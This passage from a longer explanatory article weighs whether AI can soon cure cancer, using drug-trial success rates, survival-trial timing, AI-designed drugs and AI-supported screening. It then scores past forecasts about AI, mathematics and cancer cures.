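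The drug cisplatin came from an accident in the 1960s. Barnett Rosenberg was studying how electric fields affect bacteria when platinum from his electrodes stopped them from dividing. Testicular cancer cells are unusually quick to destroy themselves when a drug damages their DNA. Many of these tumours also release proteins into the blood, which help doctors detect cancer that remains after treatment.

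Pancreatic cancer has none of these advantages. It causes few early symptoms, and in about half of patients it has already spread by the time of diagnosis. Most tumours have lost p53, a protein that helps damaged cells destroy themselves, and dense tissue around the tumour makes it harder for drugs to reach it. Five-year survival is about 13 percent.

*Tumor-Specific Success Probabilities and Factors Associated With Phase III Trials* (Yamamoto, Iwase and Maeda, 2026) examined 824 large cancer trials registered between 2007 and 2023. Only 43 percent of the trials succeeded, meaning they met at least one of their main goals. In pancreatic cancer, three of 19 succeeded, compared with 18 of 31 in melanoma, a skin cancer.

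Even pancreatic cancer is becoming more treatable. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved daraxonrasib, which blocks KRAS and related proteins, for patients whose pancreatic cancer had spread and who had already had other treatment. Patients who took it in a randomised trial lived longer, but nobody has shown that it cures them. According to Stańczak and Niazi, laboratory studies of protein structure, medicinal chemistry and conventional computer modelling were decisive in developing drugs of this kind. AI that designs new molecules had not yet produced a successful drug against KRAS.

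### How a treatment reaches patients

A new cancer drug normally goes through seven steps. The trial sizes and lengths below are FDA figures for drugs in general, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

1. **Target.** Researchers identify something the cancer depends on, often a protein.
2. **Molecule.** Chemists or biologists make something that acts on the target and that the body can absorb.
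3. **Laboratory and animal tests.** Researchers check whether it affects tumours and look for dangerous side effects.
4. **Phase 1.** Doctors give it to 20 to 100 people over several months to find a safe dose. Cancer trials usually enrol patients at this stage, not healthy volunteers.
5. **Phase 2.** Up to several hundred patients take it for several months to two years, so that doctors can look for signs that it works.
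6. **Phase 3.** Between 300 and 3,000 patients take part for one to four years. Chance usually decides who gets the new drug and who gets the best existing treatment.
7. **Approval.** Regulators review the evidence and decide whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

The whole process takes much longer than the trials, because companies need time to analyse each trial, raise money and prepare the next one. Across all diseases, the time from phase 1 to approval reached 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before. Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at the trial company IQVIA, gives these figures in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). For cancer, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a cost of $671 million, including failed drugs.

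A drug that succeeds in phase 3 may still not reach patients everywhere. *The defining question of the next decade* (2026), a guest editorial in The Cancer Letter, discusses ivonescimab, a drug for one type of lung cancer. In a trial of 532 patients, those who received it lived a median of 27.9 months, compared with 23.7 months for those on a similar drug. The trial took place entirely in China, 93 percent of the patients were men, and the FDA has not approved the comparison drug for this cancer. Doctors in China can prescribe ivonescimab, but American and European patients are still waiting for evidence that applies to them.

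### The chance of success, multiplied out

Citeline, a company that tracks drug development, and the trade association BIO published success rates for each stage in 2021, covering the previous decade. With their figures for cancer, the fate of 1,000 drugs entering phase 1 looks like this:

| Stage | Chance of passing | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 48.8% | 488 |
| Phase 2 | 24.6% | 120 |
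| Phase 3 | 47.7% | 57 |
| Regulators' review | 92.0% | 53 |

About one in 19 cancer drugs succeeds. A drug tested against two cancers counts twice, because it can work against one and fail against the other.

Other estimates differ, but most are about as low. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) puts the success rate for cancer at 4.7 percent between 2014 and 2023, against 6.7 percent for all diseases. *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology* found a rate of 3.3 percent for 2005 to 2018. Rates can vary widely from year to year. IQVIA's figure for cancer rose from 4 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2023, according to Business Wire.

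Approval also doesn't mean that a drug cures cancer. In 2014 Tito Fojo and colleagues looked at 71 drugs that the FDA had approved for solid tumours since 2002 and found a median gain in survival of 2.1 months. Some approved drugs extend survival by much more, but 53 approvals might include very few cures.

### Where AI would save the most

Drug development can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). If phase 1 to approval takes 10 of those years, about five remain for finding the target, making the molecule and testing it on animals. In the table, one part of the process changes at a time.

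| Change | Years from idea to approval | Approvals per 1,000 drugs entering phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 53 |
| Work before phase 1 is ten times faster | 10.5 | 53 |
| Safer molecules raise phase 1 success to 85% | 15 | 92 |
| Better targets double phase 2 success | 15 | 105 |
| Phase 1 to approval takes half as long | 10 | 53 |

Better targets bring the most new treatments. Drugs fail most often in phase 2, when doctors begin to learn whether attacking the target helps patients, and even a well-made molecule fails there if its target is wrong. The gain is probably larger than the table shows, since drugs with better targets should also do better in phase 3.

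Shorter trials save the most time. Halving the years from phase 1 to approval saves five years, slightly more than making all the earlier work ten times faster. Shorter trials would also help patients waiting for drugs already in trials, which faster discovery cannot do.

Faster discovery could still increase the number of approvals by sending more drugs into phase 1, if hospitals could test them all. The number of early-stage cancer programmes worldwide had already grown from 3,720 in 2015 to 11,115 in 2024, according to The Cancer Letter.

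Matching drugs to patients more carefully could improve a trial's chance of success. Yamamoto and colleagues found that the odds of success were 1.75 times as high in phase 3 trials that chose patients by a biological marker, such as a mutation. An increase of that size would raise a 40 percent chance of success to about 54 percent. The comparison doesn't prove that the marker caused the difference, because companies may use markers mainly where they already understand the disease well. But AI is suited to finding such markers in large collections of patient data.

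### Why survival trials have a minimum length

A trial can show that a drug helps people live longer only after enough patients have died for the two groups to differ by more than chance. Statisticians express the effect as a hazard ratio, the rate at which patients in the treated group are dying divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 0.75 means that the drug lowers the death rate by a quarter. For two groups of equal size, the number of deaths needed is roughly:

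deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

Here ln HR is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. The number 31.4 comes from two common standards, a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't real and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. A trial of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.75 needs about 380 deaths.

How long that takes depends on the cancer. Suppose 1,000 patients all start treatment on the same day. If half the comparison group would die within a year, the trial reaches 380 deaths in under 10 months. If only 5 percent of the comparison group die each year, it takes almost 11 years. AI can't shorten that wait, although it can analyse the results in seconds.

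Enrolling 4,000 patients would cut the second trial to a little over two years, but finding that many people also takes time. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that the median enrolment time was more than 16 months in 2025, mainly because of the number of cancer trials.

As existing treatments keep patients alive longer, researchers must wait longer to show that a new one is better. Doctors are also testing more drugs at an early stage of disease, when a cure is most likely. These trials need longer follow-up, as pharmaphorum's *ASCO 2026 reshapes oncology trial design* explains, and some patients may suffer side effects from treatment they never needed.

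Optimists have a good argument that trials could be short if AI finds very effective drugs. By the same formula, a trial of a drug that halves the death rate needs only about 66 deaths. In the slow cancer above, that would take less than two years instead of almost 11. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, worked so well that the FDA approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it.

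Proving a cure would still take longer than proving a benefit. Some breast cancers return 20 years after treatment, so a drug could be on sale for decades before doctors knew how many patients it had cured.

### Ways to shorten the wait

**Surrogate endpoints** are early measurements used in place of survival, such as whether a tumour shrinks or how long it takes to start growing again. They can shorten trials by years, and the FDA grants some drugs accelerated approval based on them while the company continues to collect evidence.

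A drug can improve a measurement such as tumour growth without helping the patient. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found no gain in survival, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011. In 2024 Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. For 43 percent of them, further trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer or better.

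Surrogate endpoints are also easier to meet. Yamamoto and colleagues found that trials measuring the time until a cancer worsened had 1.9 times the odds of success of other trials, while trials measuring survival had about half the odds of other trials. Differences between the drugs could explain some of that gap, but it is consistent with slowing a tumour being easier than extending a life.

**Adaptive designs** let researchers change a trial as results come in, under rules set in advance. They can drop a failing dose, test several drugs against one comparison group, or run phases 2 and 3 as a single trial. *Modern Clinical Trials* describes how a combined trial can avoid the pause between phases and use its phase 2 data in the final analysis. STAMPEDE, a British prostate cancer trial that began in 2005, used an adaptive design to test many treatments.

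Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers check five times and accept a 5 percent risk at each check, the overall risk is about 14 percent, so they have to set a stricter standard each time. Adaptive designs reduce wasted time and the number of patients enrolled unnecessarily, but researchers running a survival trial still have to wait for deaths to occur.

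**Simulated patients** are computer predictions of what would have happened to someone on the standard treatment. Researchers can use them to reduce the size of the comparison group. For an outcome measured on a scale, such as tumour size, the reduction in the number of patients a trial needs is the square of the correlation between predictions and results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means about 25 percent fewer patients. European regulators accepted a method of this kind in 2022 for trials with such outcomes.

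These predictions are based on patients who received existing treatments, so they can't show what an entirely new drug will do in the body. Replacing the comparison group completely with them is even riskier, because the patients in a trial may be healthier than those in old records.

Surrogate endpoints therefore save the most time, but they also carry the greatest risk of approving drugs that don't help. AI could reduce that risk by finding measurements that predict survival better, though researchers would need years of survival data to confirm each one.

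### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of 18 November 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval for cancer or any other disease, according to AIAIAI.FYI. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis, presented at a cancer conference, that found 117 drugs developed with AI had entered human trials and 60 of them had completed phase 1.

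Two of the most advanced candidates are for diseases other than cancer. One of them, zasocitinib, for the skin disease psoriasis, beat an approved drug in a phase 3 trial in June. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA should decide whether to approve it in early 2027. Whether AI discovered it is debatable, since its developers relied heavily on physics-based simulation and worked on a target that others had already validated.

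The label fits rentosertib better, because AI helped to choose both the target and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a 12-week phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell in the placebo group. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the trial mainly tested safety. The first phase 3 patient received the drug in September 2026.

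The results in cancer are mixed and mostly early. Relay Therapeutics used computer simulations of how proteins move to develop zovegalisib, a breast cancer drug that entered phase 3 in 2025. Exscientia, a British AI company, dropped a cancer drug in 2023 after concluding that no dose was likely to be both effective and safe enough.

Stańczak and Niazi report that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs across all diseases passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40 percent passed phase 2, which is roughly normal. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes the same pattern in a separate set of drugs from small companies. Of those drugs, 75 percent passed phase 1, and their phase 2 results matched those of drugs from similar companies that didn't use AI.

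The natural explanation is that AI is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but has not yet improved the choice of targets. But the samples are small, and AI companies have often chosen well-understood targets, which makes early success more likely whoever designs the molecule. If the phase 1 advantage is real, it corresponds to the third row of the table above. The larger gain, from better targets, has not appeared yet.

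### Personalised vaccines

A different approach is to train each patient's immune system to recognise their own tumour. Moderna and Merck's vaccine, intismeran, is the most advanced example. After a surgeon removes the tumour, a laboratory sequences its DNA, and an algorithm selects up to 34 mutations that the immune system is most likely to recognise. The companies then make a vaccine with instructions for producing protein fragments that contain those mutations, so that immune cells learn to attack any remaining cancer cells.

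In a phase 2 trial, 157 people with high-risk melanoma received an immune-boosting drug after surgery, and about two-thirds of them also received the vaccine. After five years, the vaccine had reduced the risk of relapse or death by 49 percent. The trial was small, so the range of uncertainty is wide, from 11 to 71 percent. A phase 3 trial with about 1,100 patients began in 2023.

The method suits a disease that differs from person to person, and targeting many mutations at once makes it harder for the cancer to escape treatment. But melanoma is a favourable case, since it has many mutations and often responds to immune treatment. The algorithm also does only part of the job, and researchers still had to wait five years to learn how many patients relapsed.

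### Screening for cancer with AI

Some of the best evidence that AI can help against cancer comes from screening, which can make a cure more likely by finding cancers before they spread. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or screening supported by AI. The AI scored each X-ray for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the others, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

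| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 81% | 74% |

Radiologists also had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they tend to be more aggressive. The 12 percent fall in their number could be due to chance, but it was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. It is not yet known whether it saves lives, because measuring that would require many more years of follow-up and many more deaths. Some of the extra cancers it found might never have caused harm.

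A larger trial, NHS-Galleri, shows why such results are worth waiting for. It evaluated a blood test that uses machine learning to look for signs of many cancers in fragments of DNA. About 142,000 people in England took part. In February 2026 the test's maker, Grail, announced that the trial had missed its main goal, a clear reduction in cancers diagnosed at an advanced stage.

### What optimists expect and how specialists reply

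Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI might help end disease within the next decade or so, adding, "I don't see why not." Amodei's forecast of five to ten years is similar. Hassabis argued that AI could cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Investors put $2.1 billion into Isomorphic in May 2026, according to Giani.

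Giani's firm, Alumni Ventures, invests in this field but predicts in its article that AI "won't cure cancer". The firm expects AI to speed up the whole cycle of developing treatments instead.

Specialists in drug development mostly accept that drug design is getting faster, but dispute how much that will achieve. Stańczak and Niazi argue that molecular design does not address the two questions that decide most cancer trials: whether hitting the target helps patients and whether the tumour becomes resistant. The Cancer Letter's editorial contends that drug candidates are plentiful, so the important question for the next decade is who decides which ones move forward, and why.

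O'Dwyer considers patient enrolment the best opportunity to speed up trials. He thinks AI may be most useful for coordinating the process, for example by shortening the gaps between trials. Current technology could achieve those gains, but Roland reports that development slowed across the industry in 2025 and that overall success rates did not change.

Maor Shlomo, an Israeli software entrepreneur, started a private fund for cancer research after his mother died of the disease. In an October 2026 interview, he said that AI can already propose thousands of drug candidates. Like the specialists, he sees the bottleneck as testing them on cells, in the laboratory and in patients. ynet's *אמא, אנחנו צריכים לקנות לך שנתיים* (2026) reports that he expects solutions within his lifetime and thinks AI may first give patients another year or two of life.

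Shlomo has a financial interest in this view. His fund had invested in seven companies by July, including one that tests drugs on samples of patients' tumours, according to ynet's *אחרי שאיבד את אמו* (2026). He reasons that better early tests could spare patients from trials of drugs bound to fail, and might persuade regulators to shorten or skip some stages. The success rates support his main point. If 19 cancer drugs enter phase 1 for each one approved, a test that identified half of the failures in advance would reduce the number entering to about 10.

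The optimists' timetable is tight even if AI invents excellent drugs immediately. At the average pace, a drug that entered phase 1 in December 2026 would reach patients at the end of 2036. Most cures that arrive before then would have to come from drugs already in trials, or from drugs that work as dramatically as imatinib did. Some cancers that are now usually fatal could well become curable by then. Curing most of the several hundred types of cancer would require AI to become much better at choosing targets, and phase 2 results for AI drugs do not yet show that improvement.

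## How earlier forecasts of this kind have turned out

People have promised cures for cancer and machines that prove great theorems since at least the 1950s, and many of the deadlines have passed. The promises about cancer have mostly been too optimistic. Forecasts about computers and mathematics were also too optimistic at first, but since about 2024 most have been far too cautious.

### What makes a forecast checkable

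Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls a puzzle that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s. Respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made it hard to say what their expertise consisted of. Tetlock spent some 20 years collecting experts' predictions and found that the average expert did little better than chance. He could score them only because he had asked precise questions. A checkable forecast needs four things:

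- an event, defined closely enough that people will agree on whether it happened
- a date
- a measure, meaning the data or the judge that will decide the matter
- a probability

When forecasts include probabilities, forecasters can learn even from an event that none of them expected. In 2022 two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one.

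A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Christiano scored 0.85 on this question and Yudkowsky 0.71. A single question gives little evidence of anyone's skill, so researchers average the score over many.

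In 李's summary, Ismail's forecast has events but no date, measure or probability. His claims could become questions like these:

| Ismail's claim | A question that someone could settle |
|---|---|
| AI capability doubles every 10 weeks | Will the longest time horizon METR measures grow at least 30-fold between October 2026 and October 2027? |
| Self-improvement is 85 percent complete | Will a leading company release a model by the end of 2027 that AI designed, trained and tested with no human decisions, according to an outside auditor? |
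| AI will solve all hard mathematical problems | Will mathematicians have accepted solutions to all seven Millennium problems by the end of 2028? |
| Physics and biology will follow | Will a panel of scientists be able to name five discoveries by the end of 2030 that depended on theorems AI proved after October 2026? |
| Cancer will become curable | Will at least half of Americans who learn in 2030 that they have pancreatic cancer be alive five years later? |

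Ismail would still have to put a probability on each question. The mathematics and cancer questions are also easier to satisfy than his claims, because they cover only seven problems and pancreatic cancer. A "no" would therefore be stronger evidence against his prediction than a "yes" would be for it.

One good model for a forecasting question is Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a play-money market on the open problems listed in a Wikipedia article as of 1 August 2025. A proof counts only if most mathematicians accept it. In April 2026 the price implied a 29 percent chance of a solution before 2027. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November.

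On another market, Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, traders bet on whether a public AI system will be more likely than an unaided human mathematician to solve a typical open conjecture in a given time. The price in April implied an 18 percent chance that this would happen by the end of 2030. Both markets had very few traders, so the prices are only a rough guide to what people believed.

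Ismail also claims that one event will lead to another, which calls for a conditional forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. For Ismail's claim, forecasters would estimate the chance of a cure for most cancers by 2036 if AI has solved all the Millennium problems by 2028, and the chance if it hasn't. If both estimates are 10 percent, solving the problems makes no difference to the chance of a cure. If the first is higher, that still doesn't prove that theorems help to cure cancer, because a very capable AI could solve the problems and cure cancer separately.

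### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what four groups had expected. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and then just slightly. Someone who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have been fairly accurate.

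Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
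| Time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution to an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

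The largest error was about mathematics. The 2054 estimate comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, who expected to wait about 30 years for something that took less than two. Todd himself had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

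Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the curve AI has been following, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a model with a tiny score can be closer to a high score than it looks.

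The forecasts that proved accurate were about the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds none. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd's sample is good evidence that most people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in sales between early 2025 and late 2026. But the results are not independent, because the same improvement in models raised scores in programming and mathematics, lengthened the tasks AI could do and brought in customers. The five surprises may therefore be little more evidence than one would be. None of the forecasts he scores is about curing a disease.

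Results differ for other selections of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five of 11, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four wrong predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

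Some of these forecasts came true later than predicted. Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase by May 2026, about when one would expect from Todd's rule for company leaders. Elon Musk's April 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any human has done worse. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, which Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, regards as the same forecast with a later date. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no reply.

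Forecasters have overestimated AI on automatically graded tests too. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, some expected scores near 90 percent by the end of 2025, but the best model reached about 80 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* still finds the forecasters' reasoning broadly right and describes the result as puzzling.

Short-term accuracy is also a weak guide to who will be right about the longer term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a large 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. AI advanced faster on benchmarks than participants had expected, but their short-term accuracy provided little evidence about whose views of the risks by 2100 were more credible. Similarly, someone who was right about FrontierMath may be no better than others at predicting cancer cures in the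 2030s.

### Litt's bet on mathematics papers

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, the number theorist who now expects AI to surpass people at most of mathematics, bet against it. The other side of the bet was Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, sets out the terms:

- By March 2030, the best AI models would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, in 2025.
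- The AI would have to do the research without detailed mathematical guidance.
- It could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper.
- Litt would be the judge.

Besiroglu bet $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. At those odds, Besiroglu would break even on average if he had a 25 percent chance of winning. Litt thought Besiroglu's chance was lower, but he expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades.

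In July 2025, after AI's gold medal at the Olympiad, Litt was still cautious. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not," 16 months before the proof came. He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each Olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years.

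Litt changed his mind well before that. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI models a week to solve ten research questions that were unlikely to be in their training data. Quanta Magazine reports that they solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Litt wrote that month that he now expected to lose, in a statement included in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He admitted that he had misjudged existing models as well as future ones.

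Litt conceded the bet in early August, three and a half years early, after OpenAI published its ten results from Astra. Each solution had cost less than a fiftieth of the bet's budget, according to OpenAI figures reported by Willison (2026). No AI paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but Litt conceded because he expected one very soon.

He told Be Giant that, besides getting the date wrong, he had wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models do excellent work, but only in what he called a "fairly small sliver" of mathematics. They still lack many of the skills that people use, but can often do without them because they know so much and are so strong in other ways.

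Litt's defeat supports only part of Ismail's forecast. AI reached the top level years earlier than a well-informed sceptic expected, but without mastering the whole subject, and Ismail predicts that it will solve all of mathematics. When discussing the bet's terms, Litt also wrote that Besiroglu should probably win if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself before 2030. Claude's proof comes close to meeting that condition, although Alpöge guided the early work.

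Most other forecasters adjusted more slowly than Litt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as observing that, one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

### Past promises to cure cancer

In December 1969 an American campaign group took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. The group proposed a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Before signing the National Cancer Act two years later, Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that split the atom and took people to the moon. The act gave the National Cancer Institute more independence and authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, but it set no deadline for a cure.

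Later promises were just as specific:

| Year | Who made the promise | What they promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer | Conquering cancer | 1976 |
| 1998 | James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, as quoted in the *New York Times* | A cure from Judah Folkman's research on tumours' blood supply | 2000 |
| 2003 | Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the National Cancer Institute | An end to suffering and death from cancer | 2015 |
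| 2016 | Jasmin Fisher, a biologist at Microsoft | Control of cancer as a chronic disease, by treating cells as programmable | 2026 |

Watson disputed the quotation. Folkman's idea did lead to drugs, including bevacizumab, but they usually delay a cancer's growth and rarely cure it.

Von Eschenbach aimed to prevent some cancers and turn others into conditions that people could live with, which was less ambitious than a cure. The goal was still missed by a wide margin. About 557,000 Americans died of cancer in 2003 and about 596,000 in 2015. Even adjusted for population growth and ageing, the death rate fell by only about a sixth.

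The American cancer death rate was about 199 per 100,000 people in 1971 and had not improved by the campaign's 1976 deadline. It rose to 215 in 1991, returned to its 1971 level only around 2000, and fell to about 142 by 2023.

The money did help. In the 1960s, about one in ten children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia survived for five years, and now about nine in ten do. Researchers also learned which genes drive many cancers, and drugs such as imatinib depend on that knowledge. The forecasters were right that more research would help, but they underestimated how many different diseases they were dealing with and how long each would take.

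Fisher's forecast is the closest to Ismail's because it also relied on computing. She thought some cancers might take five years, but the problem would definitely be solved within a decade. That decade ended in September 2026, three weeks before Ismail spoke.

### Ismail's and Kurzweil's records

Nobody seems to have scored Ismail's past predictions, so his accuracy is unknown. His best-known claim, that new organisations are ten times better, faster and cheaper than old ones, has no date or probability. The companies he and his co-authors chose as models in *Exponential Organizations* are a rough substitute for a forecast.

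Some of the companies Ismail chose for his 2014 book did very well after it came out. Tesla became one of the world's most valuable companies, Airbnb went public in 2020, and Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018. Others failed. Quirky, which made household products from the public's ideas, filed for bankruptcy in 2015, and Local Motors, which designed cars with an online community, closed in 2022. All of them were already attracting attention when Ismail chose them, so the successes are not strong evidence of his foresight.

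Kurzweil, who worked with Ismail at Singularity University, has a much longer record. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them (86 percent) correct or essentially correct.

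Outsiders have been less generous. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated roughly half of the same book's predictions for 2009 as true or mostly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu recalls reviewing several futurists in 2022, including Kurzweil, and finding both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong. The scores differ partly because many of the predictions are vague. Depending on how strict they are, judges can count a technology as "common" once it has a few million users or only once most of the population uses it.

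One of Kurzweil's clearest misses was his medical forecast that life expectancy would exceed 100 years by 2019. In the United States, it was about 79 that year, only two years higher than when he made the prediction.

Sceptics make bad forecasts too. In the same article, Luu examines the AI critic Ed Zitron, who described Meta as a dying company in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent the following year.

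### Whether mathematics and medicine differ

Recent forecasts about tasks whose results a computer can check have mostly been too cautious, while forecasts about curing cancer have been too optimistic. One likely reason is that a proof checker gives feedback far faster than a cancer trial.

Over a longer period, people have also been much too optimistic about AI and mathematics. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. The theorem prediction took 39 years if we count a proof about the rules of logic that a specialised program found in 1996, and almost 69 if we count only from the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The technology changed after 2024, and forecasters were slow to notice.

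Medicine has occasionally beaten expectations as well. In early 2020 many experts thought a Covid-19 vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months, but regulators authorised the first ones that December. Few cancer trials can produce results as quickly as the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, which recorded the 170 cases it needed for its final analysis in under four months because infections were so common.

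The forecasters also had different incentives. Campaigners, a research institute and a technology company made most of the promises about cancer, and all wanted support for their work. Many of the cautious forecasts about AI came from surveys, whose participants had less to gain from an exciting answer. The AI company leaders in Todd's comparison had something to gain, and they were too optimistic even about AI. Ismail sells advice on adapting to technology, so his incentives are closer to theirs than to those of the survey participants.

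The four failed cancer promises are weak evidence about the fifth. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success after n failures in a row as 1/(n + 2), if every success rate seemed equally likely at the start. After four failures, that chance is one in six. The estimate also assumes that the fifth promise resembles the others, but none of the earlier forecasters had AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis.
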